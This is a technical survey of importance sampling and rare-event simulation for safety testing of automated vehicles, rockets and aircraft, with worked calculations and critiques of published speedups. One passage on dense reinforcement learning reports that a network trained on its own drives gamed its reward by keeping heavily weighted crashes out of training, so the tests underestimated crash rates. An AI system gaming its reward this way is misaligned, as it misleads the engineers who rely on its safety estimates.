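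The car under test was a simple computer model with cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The researchers based the braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60. After the cut-in, the other vehicle kept a constant speed. A crash occurred if the gap fell to zero, and a conflict if the car came within 30 feet of the other vehicle's rear bumper. For injuries, the researchers scored each run with the probability of a moderate or worse injury, calculated from the impact speed, instead of 0 or 1.

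The proposal tilted the two exponential distributions. Let y be the reciprocal of the time to collision, m its nominal mean and m′ its mean under the proposal. This variable contributes the factor

(m′/m) e^(−y(1/m − 1/m′))

to the importance weight. If the proposal triples the mean, a cut-in with y at ten times its nominal mean gets a factor of about 0.004, and a very gentle one gets a factor of nearly 3. For the gap, Zhao and colleagues first replaced the Pareto distribution with the closest exponential and then tilted that, which made the calculation easier. It also carries a risk. An exponential density falls faster than a Pareto density, so the proposal may draw extremely short gaps too seldom and give them very large weights. The researchers excluded gaps under 10 centimetres, which keeps the weights finite but not necessarily small.

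The cross-entropy method set the new means separately for low, medium and high speeds. Each round simulated 500 lane changes for crashes or 100 for conflicts. For conflicts, which depend directly on distance, the search changed the gap distribution and barely changed the time-to-collision distribution. For crashes it did the reverse, because the emergency brake reacts to the time to collision.

With the means fixed, the researchers ran new lane changes and calculated the weighted crash rate. They stopped when the half-width of an 80% confidence interval fell below 20% of the estimate. Plain sampling meets this criterion after about 41 failures. For crashes, they estimated that plain sampling would need 47.1 million miles. The recordings contained one closing lane change every 7.64 miles, so that distance would include about 6.2 million of them. The crash probability was therefore about 7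 in a million per lane change, or one crash per 1.1 million miles.

They reported acceleration factors of 2,770 for conflicts, 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries. These figures compare miles, and much of the gain comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes, which a plain simulation of lane changes would also leave out. For conflicts, the weighted test took 364 runs and plain sampling took 5,900, a factor of only 16. The search had used at least 1,000 more runs, and including them reduces the factor to at most about 4.

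### Car following

In the lane-change test, the other driver's behaviour was drawn once, at the start. When one car follows another, the driver in front can speed up or brake at any moment. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) modelled this driver from 163,332 recorded events. The acceleration at each step depended on the current acceleration and speed, plus a new normally distributed random term. A test lasted up to 119 steps.

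The baseline used a wider uniform distribution in place of the normal one, and a million runs gave no usable crash rate. A crash requires a coordinated sequence of actions, but the lead car sped up and slowed down erratically. These changes largely cancelled out, so the following car had little trouble keeping its distance.

To build the successful proposal, an optimisation program calculated the most probable sequence of accelerations leading to a crash at each possible time. The simulator then picked a crash time at random and shifted the mean of each random term towards the corresponding sequence. This gave late crashes a fair chance of appearing, which had been difficult with the loops in P-CIRCA. The weight used the density of the whole mixture over crash times.

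Zhao and colleagues needed 3,840 weighted runs to estimate the crash rate, compared with 430 million for plain sampling. In a typical crash, the lead car first accelerated, the following car sped up to catch it, and the lead car then braked hard. Standard European safety tests did not include this manoeuvre. But the optimisation relied on linear equations for the following car's controller, which engineers seldom have for a car controlled by neural networks.

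### Separate models for ordinary and dangerous driving

A distribution fitted to all recorded lane changes mostly reflects the ordinary ones, but the rare extremes determine the crash rate. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017), Huang, Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the range of each variable into pieces and fitted a separate distribution to each. They had presented a first version in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016). The new model had 18 fitted parameters instead of four. In the proposal distribution, they could tilt each piece separately and change how often it was drawn. If a piece had produced no crashes during the search, they suggested still giving it a minimum share, such as 1%, so that the test could not completely miss failures there.

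The estimated crash probability was 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per lane change. On average, the piecewise proposal needed 7,840 runs and the simpler one 12,320, while plain sampling would have needed 55 million. Huang and colleagues reported an acceleration factor of 7,000 for the piecewise proposal, which excludes the search for it. They also reported that the search took 24,000 runs for the piecewise proposal and 30,000 for the simpler one. Including the search, the factors are about 1,700 and 1,300. An engineer who can reuse a proposal for several versions of the software needs to run the search only once, provided that the new versions fail in similar scenarios.

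### Why a few parameters were enough

The Michigan studies used the same stopping criterion, so their runs can be compared directly. The table leaves out search runs. Where the researchers gave no failure probability, it is calculated from the 41 failures that plain sampling needs to meet that criterion.

| Test | Failure probability | Plain runs | Weighted runs | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
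| Lane-change conflict, Zhao and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻³ | 5,900 | 364 | 16 |
| Car-following conflict, Zhao and colleagues | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 330 |
| Lane-change crash, simple proposal, Huang and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 55 million | 12,320 | 4,500 |
| Lane-change crash, piecewise proposal, Huang and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 55 million | 7,840 | 7,000 |
| Car-following crash, Zhao and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |

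The acceleration factor rises mainly because failures become rarer. Between the two car-following tests, the number of plain runs grows 400-fold, while the number of weighted runs grows by less than a fifth. The number of weighted runs is therefore a better measure of a proposal's quality than the acceleration factor, which can be large even when the proposal isn't especially good.

In the lane-change tests, a few parameters were enough because only two quantities varied at a given speed, and a shorter gap or a faster approach generally made a crash more likely. The crashes were together at one end of the distribution, and moving the means in that direction made nearly all of them more frequent. Car following involved many more random numbers, but the researchers could calculate the dangerous direction from the controller's equations.

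The lane-change model is simpler than real traffic. The van never brakes after cutting in, nobody else is on the road, and the car cannot swerve. Each additional driver would add decisions at every moment, and Chan and Kroese (2010) had already warned that cross-entropy estimates can become unreliable with so many variables. Later methods for tests with many interacting vehicles alter only a few critical moments.

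The simple proposals also assume that the engineers know roughly where failures lie. A car with a faulty sensor might fail to detect a slow van that cuts in at a comfortable distance. Tripling the mean of y would make such gentle cut-ins up to three times rarer in the test than on the road. The search can correct this only if it finds these failures, and with one mean per variable it cannot concentrate on two separate groups of crashes at once.

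### Whole driving systems in simulated traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including the neural networks that turn camera images into steering and braking. Their simulator supplied the images by rendering a realistic multi-lane highway. It treated the driving system as a black box, so the method needed no equations for the controller.

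The surrounding drivers were also neural networks. The researchers trained several networks to imitate drivers in highway recordings and fitted a normal distribution to the networks' parameters. Each draw from this distribution gave a new driving style, which could be more or less aggressive. The simulator also drew the starting positions and speeds at random. A run counted as dangerous, even without a crash, if the shortest time to collision with any other vehicle fell to a chosen limit.

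The cross-entropy method searched for driving styles and starting positions that produced more of these events. With so many variables, the weights became numerically unstable, so the researchers had to restrict the search and calculate with logarithms. They reported that the method made evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. They also claimed a speedup over driving on real roads of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, which includes the speed of the simulator.

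The range of 2 to 20 describes how many times more dangerous events the proposal produced, which is not quite the same as the reduction in runs. The increase in events equals the average of 1/w over the failures, which is never less than 1/w̄, the approximate acceleration factor. A twentyfold increase in dangerous events therefore reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of at most about 20, and by less if the weights are unequal. This gain is small compared with the Michigan figures, though part of the difference may reflect how rare the events were. O'Kelly and colleagues also used the weighted samples to rank dangerous scenarios by their probability in ordinary traffic, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

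Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha then applied a similar framework to OpenPilot, a commercially available driving system from Comma AI. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), they described their work as the first independent evaluation of such a system. They wanted a test that would adapt to each software update, because developers can tune a system to a fixed list of scenarios and gain false confidence. Their method searched for failures, produced an unbiased estimate of the risk and ranked the failures by probability.

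OpenPilot also complicated the basic theory, in which each scenario x has a fixed outcome f(x) of 0 or 1. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) later simulated the same 48 car-following scenarios ten times each, and the same starting state sometimes led to a collision and sometimes did not. (Comma AI does not claim that the software can avoid emergencies.) For such a system, each scenario has its own probability of failure, s(x).

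The weighted estimate remains unbiased, but no choice of scenarios can now bring its variance to zero. The best proposal is proportional to p(x)√s(x), and the variance that remains is

((E_P[√s(x)])² − p²)/n.

In the earlier worked example, the car failed in 1% of hard cut-ins. If those failures were pure chance, no proposal could reach a relative error of 10% in fewer than about 9,900 runs. To need fewer runs, the engineers would have to control the random events inside the software and treat them as part of the scenario.

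## Long traffic interactions: changing only the critical moments, from 2021

Most of the early car tests involved one other driver for a few seconds. On a busy motorway, many drivers make new decisions every second, and any of those decisions can lead to a collision. Re-weighting a whole drive is difficult because its importance weight is the product of the weights of all its altered steps.

Suppose that at each step another driver holds a steady speed with probability 0.658 and otherwise eases off, and that the proposal makes the two equally likely. Holding speed then has a weight of 0.658/0.5 = 1.316, and easing off has a weight of 0.684. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.1, so the correction at each step is mild. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of the whole drive is

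1.1³ ≈ 1.33 with 3 altered steps,
1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 with 100 altered steps.

After 100 steps the average weight is still 1, but a typical drive has a weight of about 0.005. A few drives with enormous weights bring the average up to 1, and a short test will probably contain none of them.

The mean of the squared weight under the proposal equals the mean weight under the nominal distribution, because E_q[w²] = ∫ p²/q = E_P[w]. Each altered step that is irrelevant to the crash therefore multiplies w̄, the average weight of a failure, by 1.1. In the earlier worked example, the proposal was 5,000 times as efficient as plain sampling. If it had also altered 97 irrelevant steps in this way, it would have needed about twice as many runs as plain sampling.

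### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, related the number of runs to the distance between two distributions. For a rare event, the estimate needs about

n ≈ e^D, with D = D(q*, q),

where q* is the ideal proposal, q is the actual one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. With many more runs than this, the estimate is close to the true probability in relative terms. With many fewer, it is probably well below it. The threshold is sharp only if the logarithm of the weight varies little among failures compared with D.

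When the steps are independent, their divergences add up, so D grows in proportion to the number of altered steps, and the number of runs grows exponentially.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also showed, using a binomial example that works like the driver above, that the variance can greatly overstate the number of runs needed. For averages over all drives, the relevant divergence is that of the proposal from the nominal distribution. It is about 0.051 per step, or 5.1 for 100 steps, which gives e^5.1 ≈ 160 runs instead of the variance-based 13,800. The logarithm of the weight fluctuates by about 3 in this example, so the figure of 160 is uncertain by a factor of about 20 in either direction. However, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that a sample of about 13,800 is necessary if it has to give accurate results for a whole class of functions.

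In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), Beh, Flayac and colleagues replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition. As failures become rarer or the number of variables grows, the relative error tends to zero if and only if w/(np) tends to zero for failures drawn as they occur in operation. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so the expected number of failures, np, must grow without limit. An importance sampler can work with fewer runs, but only if nearly all failures have small weights.

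### Natural traffic with a few altered decisions

Plain sampling works with any number of variables but is slow for rare events. Importance sampling can speed it up, but works poorly when there are many variables. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, combined the two by altering only the decisions that could soon cause a crash and leaving the rest natural. Few decisions should need altering, since most crashes develop quickly and involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

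The researchers first built a model of natural highway traffic from recordings by instrumented cars in Michigan. They kept only dry, daytime driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. Every second, each simulated vehicle chose one of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each choice was based on how often real drivers had made it in a similar situation.

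Let s be the current situation, meaning the positions and speeds of all vehicles, and let u be a manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle might make. The *criticality* of the manoeuvre is

c(u|s) = P(u|s) × P(crash|s, u),

the natural probability of the manoeuvre multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. A manoeuvre has a high criticality only if it is both plausible and dangerous. Adding up the criticalities of all 33 manoeuvres gives a total C(s) for each vehicle. At each step the simulator picks the vehicle with the highest total. If that total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero, the moment is critical and the simulator draws this vehicle's manoeuvre from altered probabilities:

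q(u|s) = (1 − λ) P(u|s) + λ c(u|s)/C(s).

This is a defensive mixture for a single decision. Its second part is the zero-variance rule for plans without loops. Feng and colleagues write ε for the natural share, 1 − λ. The vehicle behaves naturally at all other times, as do all other vehicles throughout.

The weight of the drive is the product over its critical moments k alone,

w(x) = ∏ₖ P(uₖ|sₖ)/q(uₖ|sₖ),

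because every unaltered decision has a weight of 1.

Suppose a van in the next lane has three options, and the test uses λ = 1/2. The numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| The van's manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Drifts towards the car's lane | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 0.2 |
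| Cuts in | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.455 | 0.0022 |

The van now cuts in at nearly half of such moments instead of one in a thousand. Each time it stays in its lane, the weight of the drive doubles, so after six such moments the drive already has a weight of 64. The cap on the weights, 1/(1 − λ), applies to each critical moment separately, so it protects the estimate less as critical moments accumulate.

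The chance of a crash in the third column depends on how the tested car reacts, which the engineers do not know in advance. Feng and colleagues used a *surrogate*, a simple stand-in for the car built from two standard models of driver behaviour, one for following and one for changing lanes. For car following, a learning program calculated the crash probabilities in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, the team used the surrogate to predict the car's next move and applied the car-following results. An inaccurate surrogate makes the test less efficient but does not bias it, because the natural share keeps every possible manoeuvre in the proposal and the weights use the probabilities from which the manoeuvres were actually drawn.

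The analysis divides the variance into two parts. One depends on how far the probabilities of the altered decisions are from ideal, and it grows with the number of altered decisions instead of with the length of the drive. The other measures how much the outcome depends on everything left unaltered. It is zero only if the altered decisions contain all the information about crashes that the full scenario does. The derivation assumes that the altered decisions are independent of the rest of the traffic, but in a real interaction one forced lane change affects what everyone does next. The estimate is unbiased even without this assumption, but the predicted efficiency has to be tested.

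### Results on a simulated highway

The researchers tested two simulated cars on 400-metre drives. AV-I used the same kinds of driver model as the surrogate, while AV-II had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In natural traffic, AV-I crashed once per 513,000 miles and AV-II once per 1.54 million miles. The nearest vehicles made more than 350 manoeuvres per mile, of which the simulator altered 6.5 for AV-I and 5.4 for AV-II. That is about one and a half altered manoeuvres out of roughly 90 per test, so the importance weight is a product of very few factors.

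Testing stopped when the confidence interval's half-width fell to 30% of the estimate. AV-I needed 87,400 weighted runs, compared with 43.9 million plain ones, an acceleration factor of 500. AV-II needed 23,200 weighted runs versus 141 million plain ones, a factor of 6,000. A vehicle's resemblance to the surrogate therefore did not guarantee a faster test.

AV-II crashed in 4.6% of the weighted tests, nearly 300,000 times as often as in natural traffic. The number of runs needed fell by a much smaller factor, which means that the weights of its crashes were very unequal. Run counts also varied between tests, so a single acceleration factor for such a method is only a rough figure. With natural shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, AV-II needed on average 9,400, 2,270 and 6,010 runs over ten repetitions, all well below the 23,200 of the main test.

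### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used a fixed share λ and a hand-built criticality formula that covered only the near future. In the 2023 paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set how strongly to alter each critical decision. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

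Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because noise from harmless moments hides the few useful signals, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if no action taken in it changes the expected outcome, such as the probability of a crash within the next second. They removed these states from the training data, including every drive without a critical state, and connected the remaining states directly. The reward at the end of a drive then passes back only through decisions that could have affected it.

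A short calculation shows why this does not distort the learning. Let π(u|s) be the probability with which the network chooses action u, and let v be the expected reward, which in an uncritical state is the same for every action. The average contribution of that state to the gradient is

Σᵤ π(u|s) · v · ∇π(u|s)/π(u|s) = v ∇Σᵤ π(u|s) = v ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Uncritical states therefore contribute only noise. Under the same idealised assumption as in Liu and Feng's argument, removing these states reduces the variance at least in proportion to the share removed.

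To test the idea separately, the researchers trained two networks to control the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and make it crash as often as possible. The reward was 20 for a crash and zero for any other outcome. One network trained on all the data and the other only on critical states, with no other difference. Keeping only the critical states removed 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of the drives. The network trained on the filtered data learned to cause crashes, whereas the other made no progress.

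In practice, nobody can calculate exactly which states are uncritical, so the researchers used an approximate measure of criticality, again based on a surrogate. It was meant to include every critical state and some harmless ones. If the measure misses a critical state, the network gets no training for it.

### What the network learns from

Causing as many crashes as possible does not make a good proposal, because it can concentrate on a few crash types and neglect others. The researchers derived a different reward from the variance of the estimate:

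r(x) = −f(x) · w_π(x) · w_b(x).

Here w_π(x) is the weight of the drive under the proposal being trained, and w_b(x) is its weight under the proposal that generated the training drives. A drive without a crash earns zero. A crash costs little if the new proposal would draw it often, and a lot if the new proposal would draw it seldom and give it a large weight. Averaged over the training drives, the reward is

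−E_P[f(x) w_π(x)] = −p w̄,

so the highest reward goes to the proposal with the smallest average failure weight, which is also the one with the smallest variance. The researchers rescaled the reward and clipped it to the range from −100 to 100. Clipping makes training more stable, but it also limits the penalty for crashes with the very largest weights.

Under this reward, the best possible score for a single drive is zero, which it gets if there is no crash. A network trained on drives from its own proposal could therefore improve its score by keeping the most heavily weighted crashes out of the training data. In the experiments, networks trained this way produced more and more crashes, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore generated all training drives from a fixed proposal, which chose the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 at critical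 moments and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

The trained network sets only the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, of the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment. The criticality measure still determines the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

### From 400 metres to a test track

The researchers simulated drives of up to 25 kilometres on two- and three-lane highways, with decisions every tenth of a second. They also simulated a busy roundabout in Germany. In the basic two-lane test, the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million natural drives and in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives with changed critical moments. After weighting, the rates of the different crash types agreed with those in natural traffic within the precision of the test.

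All the tests below used a relative half-width of 30%. In the 2023 tests, plain sampling reaches it after about 30 crashes.

| Test | Plain runs | Weighted runs | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 400 m, AV-I, 2021 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Highway, 400 m, AV-II, 2021 | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, AV-I, 2023 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km, AV-I, 2023 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
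| Three-lane highway, 25 km, AV-I, 2023 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, 2023 | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, 2023 | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, 2023 | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For AV-I on 400-metre drives, the learned proposal needed an average of 91,000 runs, a modest improvement on the 114,000 needed by the 2021 formula with its best fixed share. The acceleration factor rose much more, mainly because the new simulation required four times as many plain runs. The larger advance is that the drives can be longer and more varied. A 25-kilometre drive at 30 metres per second has more than 8,000 time steps, far too many to re-weight them all, but only about one in 400 was critical in the training data. The acceleration factor is lower for these drives, probably because each one has more critical moments.

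The researchers used the same trained proposal for AV-II without further training, and the test was still about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling.

The track tests used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove around a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity, both in Michigan. A computer simulated the surrounding traffic, so collisions with other vehicles caused no damage. Because the car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, the tests covered its planning and control in real motion but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

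The two track results are not comparable with the others because they used a simpler traffic model. With the full model, even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps. By the variance formula, reaching this precision in 156 runs implies an average failure weight of only about six times the failure probability, if the reported interval is accurate. The ideal ratio is 1, and in the basic highway simulation it was about 3,000. The track tests show how well the method can work when the simulated drivers are simple. The crash rates are for a car among those drivers, and how closely any simulated traffic matches real traffic is a separate problem.

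### When the tested car differs from the surrogate

If the surrogate in the van example was wrong about drifting, the real car might crash in 2% of the cases where a vehicle drifts towards its lane, rather than in 0.1%. These crashes have a weight of 0.2, about 90 times that of the cut-in crashes, and they would now be the more common kind. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the acceleration factor for this decision would fall from about 50 to about 7.5.

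Engineers could update the surrogate as test results come in. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* that existing methods of this kind worked only for fairly simple scenarios. Their own method left the test drives unchanged and adapted the analysis afterwards.

They began with several surrogates, built a proposal from each, and sampled from a mixture of the proposals. A mixture is less likely to miss the real car's weaknesses, but the poor surrogates waste runs. Owen and Zhou's control variates can remove most of that waste, using a regression with one variable for each component.

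This becomes impossible over a long drive, because every combination of surrogates at successive steps is a separate component. With 10 surrogates and a 10-second drive at 10 steps per second, the regression would have 10¹⁰² variables. Yang and colleagues therefore built *sparse* control variates from the critical moments alone. With three surrogates, a drive with two critical moments needs only nine combinations. They grouped the drives by number of critical moments, ran a separate regression in each group, and added up the results, weighted by group size.

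In simulated overtaking, this made the evaluation about ten times as efficient as using the 2021 environment alone, for several car models, and required no new test drives. An earlier version, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), also needed fewer tests than the 2021 environment in every comparison. The correction's expected value is exactly zero when its coefficients are fixed in advance. Fitting the coefficients to the same runs can introduce a small bias, which matters more for a proof than for an engineering estimate.

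Control variates can only re-analyse the crashes that the test has produced. According to Yang and colleagues' analysis, the variance stays nearly proportional to that of the best surrogate in the set, so the method helps most when at least one surrogate fails in roughly the same way as the real car. If none does, the engineers have to change the test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) does this, also for overtaking, by using dense reinforcement learning to concentrate the test on the critical scenes in which the surrogates and the tested vehicle differ most.

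## Proposals learned by neural networks, 2020 to 2026

Even in dense reinforcement learning, a hand-built criticality measure determines which vehicle to alter and which manoeuvre is dangerous. Researchers could write that measure because they knew roughly how cars collide. For a rocket landing in gusty wind, or an aircraft with drifting sensors, researchers may not know which sequence of small disturbances causes a failure, so a program has to find the failures and learn a proposal from them. Most of the methods below score how close each run came to failure and approach failure in stages, as the cross-entropy method does.

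### Splitting and subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced *subset simulation* in structural engineering in 2001. It treats a rare event as the last in a chain of less rare ones. Suppose one flight in ten brings a drone within five metres of a wall, one in ten of those brings it within three metres, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. In general, if the events F₁, F₂, …, Fₖ lie inside one another and Fₖ is failure,

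p = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(Fₖ|Fₖ₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the program simulates N scenarios from the nominal distribution and sets the first level at the score that the worst 10% reach. Markov chain Monte Carlo then makes random changes to those worst scenarios, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the level, until there are N scenarios again. The program repeats this until it reaches the failure level. *Multilevel splitting* uses the same product. In its basic form, the simulator copies a run whenever it crosses a level, and each copy continues with its own random events.

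This method needs far fewer runs than plain sampling. If the N scenarios at each level were independent, the estimate of a factor of 0.1 would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. Over k levels the total is about 9k/N, and the program makes kN runs. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 900k² runs, which is 32,400 for a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 72,900 for 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling needs 100 million runs for the first and 100 billion for the second. The actual number of runs is higher than this calculation gives because the altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from, so they are not independent. For a probability of 10⁻⁵, Wang and colleagues give about 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

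Subset simulation keeps the nominal distribution but restricts it in stages to increasingly dangerous scenarios. It estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the shares of runs that reach each successive level, instead of weighting runs as importance sampling does. The analyst needs no proposal density, and no single run can dominate the estimate through a huge weight. But the runs depend on one another, so error formulas for independent runs don't apply, and choosing the levels from the same runs adds a small bias.

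The method also relies on a score that rises steadily towards failure. If a sensor fault makes a drone hit a wall without any earlier close approach, the first selection will discard most such flights. Wang and colleagues learned the score from a neural network's internal representations instead of designing it by hand, and tested this approach on image classification and language models. They also proved a bound that holds even if the analyst stops the chain early. The bound limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but a safety proof needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below it.

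### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards every scenario below the current level, however close it came. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the sharp levels with gradual ones. Let d(x) be the margin by which scenario x avoids failure, with d(x) = 0 for a failure. Stage k uses the function

ρₖ(x) = p(x) e^(−βₖ d(x)).

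With β₀ = 0 this is the nominal density. As β grows, safe scenarios fade out and the distribution approaches the ideal proposal q*. Let Zₖ be the integral of ρₖ over all scenarios, so that Z₀ = 1. The failure probability is then

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_K₋₁) × (share of failures at stage K).

The algorithm works through the stages as follows:

1. Draw N scenarios from the nominal distribution and simulate them.
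2. Choose the next β so that the ratio of the new Z to the old one is about a fixed value α, judging by the current sample.
3. Resample the scenarios, favouring those with small margins.
4. Move each scenario several steps by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that follows gradients. One gradient leads towards more probable scenarios and the other towards failure.
5. Train a neural network on the new sample and estimate the ratio of the two Z values.
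6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a set share of the scenarios fail.

Each ratio comes from a "bridge" between two neighbouring stages:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)].

For each ratio, the program averages the numerator over the sample from stage k − 1 and the denominator over the sample from stage k. These ratios replace the importance weight. Each compares two similar distributions, so no single ratio has to compare ordinary operation directly with failure.

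The estimate is precise only if neighbouring stages overlap. The network in step 5, a *normalising flow*, increases the overlap. It transforms one distribution into another through reversible steps, so the program can calculate densities for both. Here it maps each stage's sample to a roughly standard normal distribution, and the program compares the stages after this mapping.

Sinha and colleagues allowed every method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the system. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

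| Simulated system | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
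| Racing program 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the rockets, the random inputs were 100 numbers describing wind gusts, and a failure was a touchdown more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. The squared errors imply acceleration factors of about 110 for the first rocket design and 11 for the second. They imply factors of 3 to 8 for the hill and racing tests, but ten trials are too few to measure these factors well. In the hill test, plain sampling with 100,000 runs should have a relative error of about 79% rather than the measured 49%, so the true gain is probably larger.

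The new method improved most on splitting for systems whose failures were hard to reach. In the hill test, the dangerous starting conditions formed a thin, irregular region, and splitting did worse than plain sampling. Other researchers had formally verified this controller for a range of starting positions, but only with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial speed, the controller sometimes failed.

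The method needs a simulator that can calculate gradients. The racing simulator could not, so the researchers estimated the gradients with a statistical surrogate. Their error analysis assumes a very large sample and long Markov chains, so it doesn't provide a confidence bound for a test of fixed length. They note, however, that the trained flows can serve as importance samplers. An analyst could draw a fresh, independent sample from one and compute ordinary weights.

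### Searching in a flow's latent space

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train the flow once, before the search. They simulate many runs from the nominal distribution and use them to train the flow T to turn standard normal random numbers z into realistic outcomes x = T(z). The space of z is the *latent space*. Failures that form narrow, separate regions among the outcomes may form rounder regions in latent space, where a mixture of normal distributions can fit them more easily.

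The program maps known failures into latent space and encloses each group in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. The cross-entropy method, or a related method that also uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, then moves a proposal q(z) towards the ellipsoids in stages. The weight is simple to compute. Transforming z into x divides both the nominal and the proposal density by the same volume factor, which cancels:

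w = φ(z)/q(z),

where φ is the standard normal density.

The three test systems were a wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner and an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. Their failure probabilities were 0.72%, 0.62% and 0.43%, far higher than those that require importance sampling. With the cross-entropy method in latent space, the average estimate was 46% too high for the robot, 4% too low for the car and 61% too low for the aircraft. The same method applied directly to the outcomes gave estimates 92%, 96% and 100% too low.

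The latent search was better than the direct one, but counting failures in the training data would have been better than either. The researchers trained the robot's flow on 100,000 runs, which would contain about 720 failures and give a relative error of 4%. Counting failures in the aircraft's million training runs would give an error of 1.5%.

The method also has a source of error that more sampling cannot remove. The program does not simulate the points it draws in latent space, and it counts a point as a failure if it lies inside an ellipsoid. The result is therefore the probability that the flow assigns to the ellipsoids, which is wrong if the flow or the ellipsoids fit badly. The approach is most useful when engineers change the definition of failure but not the system, because they can then reuse the flow.

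A neural proposal is not always necessary. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, used mixtures of normal distributions whose shape can be adjusted in only eight directions. Their F-16 test had 202 random inputs per run. With that many inputs, an unrestricted normal distribution needs 20,503 numbers to describe its spread, while a restricted one needs about 1,600. The restricted mixtures had the smallest error in all five comparisons with unrestricted mixtures. Kruse and colleagues did not compare the restricted mixtures with neural proposals.

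### Proposals that depend on the current state

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, divided the problem into time steps. At each step a neural network receives the current state sₜ, such as the aircraft's height and roll angle, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The simulator draws the next disturbance uₜ from it. Everything else in the simulation follows its usual probabilities and cancels, leaving the weight

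w(x) = ∏ₜ P(uₜ|sₜ)/q(uₜ|sₜ).

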